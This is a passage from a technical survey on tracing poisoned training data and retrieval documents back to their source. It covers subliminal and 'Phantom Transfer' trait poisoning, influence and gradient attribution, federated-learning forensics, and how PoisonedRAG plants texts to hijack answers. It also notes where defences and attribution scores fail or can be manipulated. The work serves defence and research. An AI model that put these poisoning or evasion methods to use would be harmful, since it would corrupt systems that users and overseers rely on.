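The ranking puts the poisoned examples first when clean examples greatly outnumber them. When clean examples are scarce, each one matters more than a poisoned one, so an investigator who followed the ranking would blame the clean data. The scores also badly understate the clean data's effect as a group. In the last row, they add up to 0.17 for the poison and 0.01 for the clean data, yet removing the poison would lower v from 0.76 to 0, and removing the clean data would lower it to 0.03. A real network has far more than two coefficients, so someone would have to test whether its scores behave the same way.

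### Who is responsible when both parts are necessary

In the number-list experiment, removing either the poison or the clean lists eliminates the German answers. Under the counterfactual definition, each part is therefore responsible for all 72 percentage points, which adds up to 144. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could be added and assigns 36 points to each. These add up to the correct 72, but half the blame falls on whoever supplied the clean lists.

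The poison determines which behaviour appears and what triggers it. Teachers that answered in Spanish or French produced similar results, and one model learned five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language. The clean lists contain no information about the behaviour or its trigger, and they are interchangeable, since other lists of the same kind should work as well.

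This suggests testing the suspected examples by replacing them instead of deleting them. The investigator swaps in counterparts from a trusted source, keeping the prompts and format, and trains again. Replacing the lists for Michael with new ones from a model that has no hidden instruction should remove the backdoor, while replacing the other users' clean lists with new clean lists should leave it in place. The replacements have to be the same kind of example, because replacing the clean lists with general instructions also removed the backdoor.

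A company that traces the failure to the clean lists and deletes them may find that the model behaves well. But the poison is still in its training data, and the next delivery of clean lists could bring the backdoor back. A company that checks each vendor's data by training a model on that data alone could also approve the poisoned delivery. The clustering method of Shan and colleagues discards only clusters that the failure doesn't depend on, so it might miss the poison too. If unlearning the clean lists also weakens the backdoor, the method can't discard either cluster, and the investigator concludes that there was no poison.

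### A trait that the documents do not show

Poison can also be hard to separate because no single document visibly contains it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to admire a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary instructions briefly. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. One remaining answer, to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, was "59°". They fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them to name favourites, such as their favourite leader.

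The trained models often named the subject, but the rate varied widely. With data from a Gemma-3 teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers but Catholicism in only 12%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 74% and 40%. Models trained on clean data scored 0% in both cases.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model was given the subject and exact details of how the attack worked, and judged which examples to remove. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on examples of the poison could tell five datasets apart with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the work, the researchers say they don't know what the poison is. It is not confined to examples related to the subject and does not depend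 only on the wording of the examples.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists possible reasons why traits survive the filtering of fine-tuning data. Some examples may contain versions of the trait too mild to detect. Another possible reason is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text (such as the number lists above) written by a model with the same starting parameters. Subliminal learning cannot fully explain Phantom Transfer, because the trait also passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1.

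Clean data had the opposite effect here to what Clarke and colleagues found. The attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had found that clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents an attack needed. The reason may be, according to a comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, that clean answers to the same sort of question contradict a general liking for Reagan, while clean text without a trigger does not contradict a rule about what to do when the trigger appears.

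The regression agrees with this reasoning. Without a trigger, only u is left, and the minimum is at

u = n_p / (n_p + a + q n_c)

When a is small and the clean data closely matches the poison, u is roughly the poisoned share of the data, which is 40% in both mixtures above. With a trigger, the same clean data lowers u but raises v. To tell whether clean data weakened or strengthened an attack, an investigator therefore needs to know whether something in the input distinguished the poison from the clean data.

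### What gradients recovered

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Phantom Transfer in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) to test whether attribution could find a trait that is not obvious in the documents. Their method, GradDiff, does not require knowing the trait in advance. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the *GhostBusters* post, they had 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean one, and used Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student.

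GradDiff found a theme for each of four subjects: British spelling for the United Kingdom, devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Reagan and Soviet history for Stalin. The labels from ActDiff, a competing method, were less clearly connected to the subjects. GradDiff's result is impressive because the text no longer contained obvious references to the subjects. But an investigator wants something more specific than a theme. "US politics" does not identify Reagan, and "British spelling" could describe text from any British supplier.

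The researchers also tried to pick out the documents that mattered most. They compared random choice, a language model acting as a judge, and two gradient methods. The gradient methods were MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, and their own SwapMagic, which scores the effect of swapping a document for its twin. At the start, the trained model mentioned the subject in 63% of its answers. The table shows Barlark's figures for two experiments.

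| Method of choosing | Mentions after replacing 1% of the poison with clean twins | Mentions after putting poison into half of a clean dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

Replacing the right 1% of the 4,000 documents, about 40, halved the effect, so a small influential set did exist. But the other 99% still produced mentions in 31% of answers, so deleting only those 40 would not make the data clean. The choice of documents also mattered in the second experiment, where a random half of the poison had no measurable effect but the half that SwapMagic chose had a slightly larger effect than all of it.

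Reading the documents also worked when the researchers knew which trait to look for. Barlark reports that the judge and MAGIC gave the strongest reductions when the researchers removed known poison. But in the 1% test, the judge's choices lowered mentions by 9 percentage points, MAGIC's by 26, and random choices by 2. In Epifano's experiment with bad medical advice, reading worked better than attribution. Gradients therefore seem to help most when the trait is hard to see and the investigator wants the few documents that matter most.

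Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the conditions were unusually favourable. An investigator would have a clean twin for every document only if they could run the teacher again without its hidden instruction. The methods were also slow and expensive, and first attempts in more realistic settings failed. Replacing random documents with clean twins also helped a little, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data.

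### Edited documents and missing ones

The poison may also be a slight change to a document that was already in the training data. In *Infusion* (2026), Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used influence estimates in reverse to find small edits that would shift a model towards a chosen behaviour. On CIFAR-10, editing 0.2% of the training images was competitive with inserting explicit poison. Some of the effect carried over between two types of image network, so one edited dataset could affect several models.

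The results for language were much weaker. In experiments on small models, the edits sometimes made the target output more probable, but rarely enough to change what the model wrote. They worked best at strengthening behaviour the model had already learned. The threat has been demonstrated for image classifiers, but for now it is only a possibility for language models.

Edits of this kind make it harder to trace a bad example to its source. A provenance record may correctly identify the honest supplier of the original photograph but not whoever changed it later. Deleting the photograph would also remove its ordinary contribution along with the edit. If the supplier still has a copy, comparing the training file with it would show whether the file was changed, and the original could then be restored. Influence scores may help investigators decide which files to compare, because the attacker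 used the same kind of estimate to choose the edits.

Someone can even do harm by choosing what a model doesn't train on. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned models on lists of uniformly random numbers, with no teacher and no planted text. They estimated how training on each number would affect the model's answer when asked for its favourite animal, and then excluded some numbers from the loss, which changed the models' favourite animals. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds. The paper is a preliminary note, and Long and Paulo don't know why the method works. If the result holds up, an investigator could inspect every number the model trained on and find nothing wrong, because the only evidence would be the record of which numbers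 the training program skipped.

### Tracing a concept instead of an output

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Influence* that ordinary influence functions often favour training text that shares words with the test output over text that caused the behaviour. Their method, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures influence on a direction inside the model instead of on a single output. A direction is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil". Researchers can find one by training a simple classifier on the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often interpret.

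If C(θ) measures how strongly the model's activations point in that direction, the influence function becomes

score(z) = −(1/n) ∇C(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*)

The formula needs the minus sign because C rises as the behaviour becomes stronger, whereas the loss on a failure event falls.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that mixed ordinary examples with misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical errors. Concept Influence separated the bad examples from the ordinary ones better than standard influence functions did. Several methods also found subsets of 10% to 20% of the data that made a model more "evil" than the full dataset did. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1% with all the data to about 10% with the chosen subset. The remaining data had apparently suppressed the behaviour, which is again the opposite of homeopathic learning.

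They also prove that two other techniques are first-order approximations of the same score. Both use the model's activations from before fine-tuning and run more than 20 times faster than gradient methods. One, Vector Filter, selected the safest 5% of OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of real chat data. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection and had a substantially lower "evil" score.

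The fast versions become less accurate when the training data and the failure come from very different domains, as when training on insecure code leads a model to give harmful advice. The full gradient version works better in these cases but takes a lot of compute. A bigger limitation for tracing is that the investigator usually has to specify the concept first. That is easy if a model starts praising violence, but harder if it once misread a stop sign. However, Kowal and colleagues report that features from a crosscoder, a related tool, can detect data that plants a hidden trigger even if the investigator doesn't already know about the backdoor.

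Tracing a model's internal structure sometimes does lead to a small share of the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used influence functions to find the training samples behind particular attention heads in the Pythia family of small language models. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of the text. Removing or adding a small fraction of the most influential samples significantly changed how those heads developed, while random changes had no effect. Repetitive structured text, such as LaTeX and XML, was especially important. However, these heads are useful parts of an ordinary model, and the study did not look for poisoned data.

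### Scoring regions of the training data

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of the pretraining data support different abilities in OLMo3-7B, an openly documented language model. They also stopped relying on scores for individual documents, but this time because the scores were too noisy. They computed the scores with TrackStar and added them up over 576 bins, grouped by topic and kind of text.

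Three tests of science reasoning and academic knowledge drew on much the same bins of training data, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between their profiles. The profile for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, correlated with theirs at 0.21 at most. The data that supported SocialIQA came from literature, writing on social life, and formats such as customer support and question-and-answer forums.

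They checked the scores by making the model unlearn, for each topic, the 200 documents with the highest influence, and comparing the damage with that from unlearning five times as many random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The effect on the other tests was weaker, absent or reversed. This is modest evidence that the scores identify more than a topic, and it supports the map much better for the ability SocialIQA tests than for the rest. According to *Capabilibara*, the project's web page, the computation took about 37,000 hours on Nvidia H200 graphics cards.

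Adding up scores by topic would probably hide a small attack. If C4 were split into 576 equal bins, each would hold about 634,000 documents, and 250 poisoned ones in a single bin would make up 0.04% of it. Grouping documents by supplier would suit an investigator better, as long as thousands of ordinary scores don't hide a few strong ones in the sum. Rose and colleagues avoided that problem by averaging only the highest scores for each data owner.

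## What must an investigator have access to?

Investigators compute most of these scores from gradients, whether they are scoring single documents or whole suppliers. To compute gradients, they need white-box access to the model, meaning they can read its parameters, not just send it inputs and see its answers. The table shows what each main method requires.

| Method | Final parameters | Checkpoints | Training set | Training settings | Failing input | Retraining |
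|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | No | Yes | Loss function | Yes | To confirm the result |
| TracInCP and GAS | Optional | Yes | Yes, or stored gradients | Loss function and learning rates | Yes | To confirm the result |
| Clustering with unlearning | Yes | No | Yes | Enough to fine-tune the model | Yes | Fine-tuning for every cluster tested |
| Delta-Influence | Yes | No | Yes | Loss function | Yes, plus altered copies | To repair the model |

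Every method needs the failing input, because the investigator has to compute the loss on the wrong answer or the gradient of that loss. A similar input will do only if it causes the same failure. A company that logs only its model's answers may have nothing to trace, and a compressed copy of a photograph may have lost a faint trigger.

An investigator needs the training set because a method can attribute a failure only to examples it has scored. Influence functions also use the training set to estimate the Hessian, though a random sample is often enough for this. Clustering with unlearning needs the whole training set, because its fine-tuning step has to keep the network accurate on everything outside the cluster.

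TracInCP and GAS recompute the gradients at every checkpoint and weight each result by the learning rate at that time. An investigator therefore needs the saved parameters and learning rates, which Hammoudeh and Lowd record at regular intervals during training. Someone has to set this up before training starts, without knowing what the failure will be. Rose and colleagues warn that evenly spaced checkpoints may work poorly if the model learns the attack very early or very late.

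All of the methods can produce a list of suspect training examples without retraining the model from scratch. The investigator retrains the model afterwards, to confirm the list or make a repair. Retraining requires the original training program and enough computing power to run it, preferably several times.

### With only the final model

Someone who downloads a model from a platform such as Hugging Face often gets only its final parameters. If the training data is also available, influence functions, Delta-Influence and clustering with unlearning work unchanged. GAS, however, can compute only one cosine similarity per example, which made it noticeably worse at finding clean-label poison.

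Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the final model alone can't show how much an example contributed during training. The investigator can only measure how sensitive the finished model is to that example if training continues:

sensitivity(z) = F(after more training without z) − F(after more training on all the data)

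F is again the loss on the failure event. The subtraction removes the effect of the extra training itself, and averaging over many random orders of the data removes much of the noise. Influence functions and gradient dot products both approximate this sensitivity. The derivation doesn't require the loss to be convex or training to have converged.

A poisoned example's sensitivity may be much smaller than its contribution, because the network has already learned the backdoor and the other poisoned examples stay in the data. Wei and colleagues leave out only one example at a time and suggest groups of examples as a subject for further study.

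Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods with actual further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and the SST-2 film reviews. Plain dot products matched further training best at first, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions held up better over time but never matched as closely as dot products did at their best. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and on a language model fine-tuned for the film reviews, and they concede that the estimates there may not resemble further training at all.

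These results may be too pessimistic for tracing, because the researchers picked training examples at random and estimates tend to be more reliable at the top of a ranking. The comparison also measured how well estimates matched the effects of further training, not how well they found poison. Dividing gradients by their length generally made that match worse, but it also lets GAS find poison that a network has fully learned. Clustering with unlearning is probably the best choice when only the final model and the data are available, since it tests groups of examples and doesn't need checkpoints.

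### When some or all of the training data is secret

Many developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data. An investigator can compute the gradient of the failure event but has no training examples to compare it with. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) consider this a more severe obstacle than a hidden model, because attribution measures the contributions of known examples. They point to a different technique, membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example.

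An investigator who suspects a certain web page could combine an influence score, which estimates how training on the page affects the failure, with membership inference, which gives some evidence of whether the model trained on it. But the investigator has to find the page first, perhaps by searching a public collection such as C4. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. That could help narrow the search, but a summary contains no examples to score.

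A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has its own fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. If the poison was in the pretraining data, a ranking of the fine-tuning data will still put some example at the top, and the investigator may wrongly blame it. Running the failing input through the original download is a quick way to check whether the failure predates fine-tuning, but it can miss a backdoor that shows only after the model has learned a new task. For example, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining that made an agent run the attacker's command, which a model can do only after it has learned to act as an agent.

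A better test is to fine-tune the original download again on trusted data for the same task. If the failure comes back, the poison was already in the download. Otherwise, the company has good reason to trace its own data. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training, so this test should have revealed it.

### Can a substitute model stand in?

An investigator who has the training data but can only query the model can train a substitute model on that data and compute influence scores from the substitute. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TRAK scores. They judged a substitute by training models of the target's design on 50 random subsets of the data and checking how well the substitute's scores ranked those models' outputs. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for an uninformative one.

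| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
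| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A smaller substitute model loses surprisingly little if its design is similar to the target's, but one with a very different design is nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the substitute should belong to the same family as the target. Belonging to the same family isn't enough, though, since in their results ResNet-18 did worse than a TinyResNet with less than a hundredth of its parameters. The scores are also modest. For GPT-2, even a substitute of identical design reached only 0.17.

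Query access itself hardly improved the substitutes. The researchers trained the substitutes to imitate the target's answers, a technique called distillation. The largest gain was 0.03, for the smaller ResNet-9, and several substitutes got slightly worse. Two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients.

None of these experiments involved a poisoning attack. Query access should be more valuable in a real trace, because the investigator can reproduce the failure and check whether the substitute fails on the same input. A substitute trained on stickered signs will probably learn to respond to the sticker too. Poison made for a single photograph depends more on how a particular network represents images, so a substitute may classify that photograph correctly, leaving the investigator with no failure to trace.

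Zhang and colleagues also computed scores from models that had not been trained on the data. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the original model's scores did slightly better than the fine-tuned model's, at 0.18 and 0.16. If this holds for poison, an investigator could trace a private fine-tuned model's failures using the public model it started from and the fine-tuning data. The public model hasn't learned the poison, so the low-loss penalty shouldn't hide the poisoned examples.

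### Finding malicious clients in federated learning

Federated learning keeps training data private by having many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data. In each round, a server sends the clients the current model, and each client trains it and sends back an update, the change in the parameters. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them. It never sees the training examples, so it can't compute their individual gradients, but it can tell from each update in which direction that client's training moved the parameters.

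FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, uses the updates in place of training gradients. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates every ten rounds or so. After a failure, it gives client i the score

s(i) = −Σₜ αₜ ∇F(wₜ) · gₜ(i)

where wₜ is the shared model in saved round t, αₜ the learning rate and gₜ(i) the client's update. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. Honest clients with many images of the attacker's class also score high, so the server computes a second score, s′(i), for an unrelated input with the same label.

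The server then clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average s is positive. For each one, it divides the average s′ by the average s. Malicious clients should have a low ratio because they mainly affect the failure event. The server flags as malicious every cluster whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clusters combined.

This rule always flags at least one client as malicious if any cluster remains, because the lowest ratio can't exceed the combined ratio. The server therefore has to check first whether the failure was an attack. Otherwise, it may flag honest clients. In one experiment where the trigger was too small to work, FLForensics flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones.

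Jia and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, the score difference s′ − s is never larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. The first assumption is that a malicious update, applied alone, always leaves the loss on the failure event no higher than an honest update would, and the loss on the unrelated input no lower. The second is that the loss changes linearly over one update, so the dot product gives the exact change. The result follows from adding up the changes over all rounds.

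This guarantee is weak because the first assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem allows ties and doesn't show that the clustering will separate the two groups. It also assumes the unrelated input is a real one, but the main experiments used random noise instead and rescaled every update to length 1. The evidence for FLForensics therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

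Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations, and its lowest accuracy was 95%. It never flagged more than three honest clients as malicious, but typically flagged about ten when it used only the failing input and no second score. The clustering system of Shan and colleagues, which was given the clients' private data for this comparison, had an accuracy between 60% and 100%.

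FLForensics also did well on a clean-label attack, finding all the malicious clients but wrongly flagging five honest ones. It didn't work on attacks meant to worsen the model's overall performance, because the failing input in those attacks has no distinguishing feature.

Jia and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade FLForensics only by making the attack ineffective. Their experiments mostly support this, depending on what counts as ineffective. When malicious clients attacked in each round with a probability of 20%, FLForensics missed 35% of them. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 20%, but a backdoor that works one time in five would still be dangerous in a car.

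The server also has to store a lot of data. For a small CIFAR-10 network, 150 checkpoints with 100 clients took up 15 gigabytes. Storage grows in proportion to model size, so the same record for a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 485 terabytes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that stored updates also create a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training. If the clients encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the sum, FLForensics has no individual updates to score.

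### Ranking data owners who keep their data hidden

Hospitals or banks that want stronger privacy can use secure multi-party computation. Each data owner splits its data into shares that reveal nothing on their own and sends them to several servers, which train the model together without any server seeing the data. Rose and colleagues' method, UTrace, traces failures in this setting.

The owners may have left by the time a failure occurs, or the law may have required them to delete their data. UTrace therefore computes the gradients during training and stores them in shared form. To save space, it uses only the last layer or two of the network and compresses each gradient with a random matrix. It generates a new matrix for every checkpoint so that a bad one can't affect them all. After a failure, the servers compute GAS scores from the stored gradients and give each owner the average of its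 k highest scores.

Averaging over all of an owner's examples would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose an owner has 5,000 images, five of them poisoned with a score of 0.9, while the clean images average 0. The poison raises the owner's overall average by less than 0.001. If the owner's highest-scoring clean images each score 0.3, the poison raises the average of the top 32 from 0.3 to 0.39. In the experiments, averaging the top 32 scores worked well for several attacks. UTrace reveals only the owners' scores, because scores for single examples could show whether a particular person's record was in the data.

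The table shows how many of the malicious owners UTrace identified in a group of ten owners of CIFAR-10 data. The cut-off was meant to wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent owners. The subpopulation attack uses false labels to make the network fail on one subgroup of the data.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% |
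| Witches' Brew (clean-label) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The rankings were much better than these percentages suggest. For Witches' Brew, a malicious owner always ranked first, even when four malicious owners shared the poison and none of them passed the cut-off. An investigator can therefore use UTrace to decide whom to examine first, but its results often can't support an accusation on their own. This is partly because several malicious owners make each other look normal when the cut-off depends on comparing owners.

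Keeping the data private takes a lot of computing time. For the CIFAR-10 model, preparing the gradients took 374 hours on a fast local network, or 1,372 hours with a protocol that also protects against servers that deviate from it. After that, each trace took less than a minute with the simpler protocol and three to four minutes with the stronger one. Over a simulated long-distance connection, a trace took almost two hours with the simpler protocol and just over six with the stronger one.

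### Trusting whoever supplies the model

An investigator usually gets the model, the checkpoints and the training data from the company whose model failed. That company may prefer to blame a vendor rather than its own staff. It could leave out the checkpoints at which the poison had the most effect or report false learning rates, either of which would change every TracInCP and GAS score. It could also hand over a different model.

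*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* shows how effectively a different model can distort influence estimates. The trainer picks one training image and searches for model parameters that make it the most influential image in the dataset. The attack succeeded for 64% of the chosen images on CIFAR-10 and for 74% and 88% on two other datasets, while lowering accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never made it the most influential.

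A trainer who merely invents scores takes a bigger risk, because genuine influence scores have a mathematical structure that an auditor can check with a modest number of test inputs. To detect an altered model, the auditor would need access to the training program or its logs. The researchers tested the attack only on linear classifiers built on a fixed network's features, and they proved that it can't manipulate the scores of some examples. They also measured influence on a whole test set, so they didn't show that a company could frame a vendor for one particular failure.

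Data suppliers can manipulate scores too. Unusual examples tend to be influential, and one of Wang and Deng's attacks exploits this. The supplier alters its data slightly until the current model gets it wrong, which requires only query access. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, a client in federated learning adds synthetic examples of classes that its own data lacks. It tunes them so that their gradients resemble the model's recent progress in direction and length. This raises the client's share of credit and lowers the shares of most honest clients, without reducing the model's accuracy.

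These attacks concerned credit rather than blame, but they suggest that an honest supplier could come under suspicion because of another participant's manipulation, or just because its data is unusual.

### Checking the scores and the data

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) gives certified bounds on how much gradient-based scores, such as TRAK's, can change when the data distribution shifts. It also proves that an example's self-influence determines how sensitive its scores are to these shifts, so an investigator could treat scores for examples with high self-influence more cautiously. The bounds don't address cases where a company gives the investigator the wrong model.

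*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a way to check attribution scores from an untrusted party. Good scores should predict how the model would behave if it had trained on a different subset of the data. A verifier can test this by training models on a few random subsets and measuring the error of the predictions. A small error isn't enough to trust the scores, because a company that pays data suppliers by influence could halve every score and still keep the error tolerable. The verifier wouldn't know that honest scores would predict far better.

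The verifier therefore also estimates the smallest error that any set of scores could achieve, and accepts the company's scores only if their error is within a tolerance ε of that minimum. The company does part of the work, and the verifier spot-checks it. The number of models the verifier must train grows as 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With high probability, even a company with unlimited computing power can't get bad scores accepted.

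However, "bad" here refers to the scores as a whole. If each random subset includes each example with probability one half, the extra error is the sum of the squared differences between the company's scores and the best possible ones. With ε = 0.01, the company could raise 100 scores by 0.01 each and still pass. When single examples have small effects, that could shift the blame from one vendor to another. Reducing ε to 0.001 would require 100 times as many training runs, and even a few runs would be too expensive for a large language model.

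Karchmer and colleagues also assume that both sides agree on the training set, so their check can't reveal whether the company removed some files before handing over the rest. Ruling that out would require proof of which data the model trained on. The company could provide this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the training files, their order and each checkpoint as training proceeds. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. An auditor could later choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerun the training between them on the listed files and compare the result. Small numerical differences between computers would complicate the comparison, and if the company secretly trained on extra data between two checkpoints, the auditor would catch it only by choosing that interval.

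### From the example to the culprit

The investigator needs a provenance record that states who delivered each example, when it arrived, and its hash on arrival, because even a proven list of training files doesn't show who supplied them. If the file used in training has a different hash, someone changed it after delivery, and the supplier may be innocent. Shan and colleagues describe a server break-in of this kind. The record should also keep a separate entry for every copy, because gradients can't distinguish identical images from different vendors.

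If only the company keeps the record of where its training data came from, it could rewrite that record. Suppliers can make this harder by digitally signing their deliveries. Each entry can also include the previous entry's hash, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash, and an outside party can keep copies of the latest hash to expose such changes. These measures help little with web data, because the record can show a page's address and download time but not who wrote or edited the text.

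FLForensics and UTrace score the participants directly, so the investigator doesn't have to trace a poisoned example to its supplier. But Jia and colleagues classify genuine clients as malicious if an attacker has taken them over. A hospital whose computer sent the poison may therefore be another victim, in which case finding the culprit requires an ordinary investigation of who broke into that computer.

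## Why do these methods not carry over directly to retrieval systems?

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents related to a question from a database and gives them to a language model to answer from. An attacker who plants a document in that database can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. The poison is then in the model's input, so an investigator who searches the training data won't find it.

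### How planted documents steer an answer

A RAG system consists of a database, a retriever and a language model. The retriever relies on an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings. The system computes the embeddings of all its documents in advance. When a question q comes in, the encoder computes E(q), and the retriever gives each document d a similarity score:

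s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Some systems use the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings instead. The retriever then keeps the K documents with the highest scores, a step called top-K selection. The system puts these documents and the question in a prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can control the answer to a chosen question by planting a handful of texts. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook when someone asks who runs OpenAI. A planted text has to rank among the top K for that question and, once it is in the prompt, lead the language model to the wrong answer. The attacker therefore builds it from two pieces. The first is written by a language model and supports the wrong answer. The second makes the text similar to the question, and in the simplest version it is the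 question itself. An attacker who can read the retriever's parameters can adjust the wording of the second piece to raise the similarity further.

The simple version had an attack success rate of 97% with five planted texts per question, less than 0.0002% of a database that held 2,681,468 clean texts. The attacker could not read the database and had no access to the retriever or the language model. Planting the texts may not be hard, since many databases draw on Wikipedia, news sites or the open web. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

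The conditions favoured the attacker. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the retrieved documents include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. With five planted texts and five retrieved documents (K = 5), every document in the prompt can be a planted one.

Retraining the model without the planted texts would change nothing, because they were never in the training set. Some training examples would still get the highest influence scores, perhaps ones that taught the model to rely on documents in its prompt, but those examples are not the poison. A quick check is to ask the language model the same question without any documents. If the wrong answer disappears, the documents are the likely cause.

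### The argument against gradients

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* states the tracing task as an optimisation problem. Let D be the database and Q a set of questions that users have reported, where tᵢ is the wrong answer to question qᵢ. Write R(q, K, D∖P) for the top K documents after the investigator has deleted a set P. The task is to find

P* = argmin over P ⊆ D of (1/|Q|) Σᵢ 1[LM(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, K, D∖P)) matches tᵢ]

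LM stands for the language model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer matches the reported one and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the share of reported failures that persist after the deletion. As stated, the problem could usually be solved by emptying the whole database, which would be useless, so the investigator also has to keep harmless documents out of P.

The paper gives three reasons why gradients cannot solve this problem:

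- The owner of a RAG system often rents the retriever and the language model from other companies and cannot read their parameters.
- Top-K selection and the match test are discrete, so a small change in their inputs has either no effect or a sudden one.
- The investigator would need a gradient for every text in a database that may hold millions or billions of them.

A small example shows the problem with top-K selection. Suppose K = 2 and the database holds a clean document with a similarity of 0.82, a poisoned one with 0.80 and another clean one with 0.70. The system answers wrongly whenever the poisoned document is in the prompt. The table shows the effect of lowering the poisoned document's similarity.

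| Similarity of the poison | Documents in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Honest (0.82), poison | Wrong |
| 0.79 | Honest (0.82), poison | Wrong |
| 0.71 | Honest (0.82), poison | Wrong |
| 0.69 | Honest (0.82), honest (0.70) | Right |

Lowering the poison's similarity from 0.80 to 0.79 doesn't change the prompt, so the gradient with respect to that similarity is zero. The gradient is also zero for the honest document at 0.70, which had no part in the failure. If the poison's similarity falls just below 0.70, the poison drops out of the prompt and the answer flips. The output jumps at 0.70, so it has no gradient there. *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about top-K selection in general. An investigator who ranked documents by this gradient would give all of them, including the poison, a score of zero.

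### How far the argument holds

Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. Whether an owner can read the parameters depends on the product. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a campus assistant at the University of Mississippi, which runs on OpenAI's closed encoder and language model, and NVIDIA's ChatRTX, whose default retriever is public. Top-K selection would remain discrete even if every parameter were public.

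The match test is easier to work around. An image classifier's final label is also discrete, so influence methods use the loss on the wrong label, which changes smoothly. The owner of a RAG system could likewise use the probability that the language model assigns to the wrong answer, if the provider discloses it.

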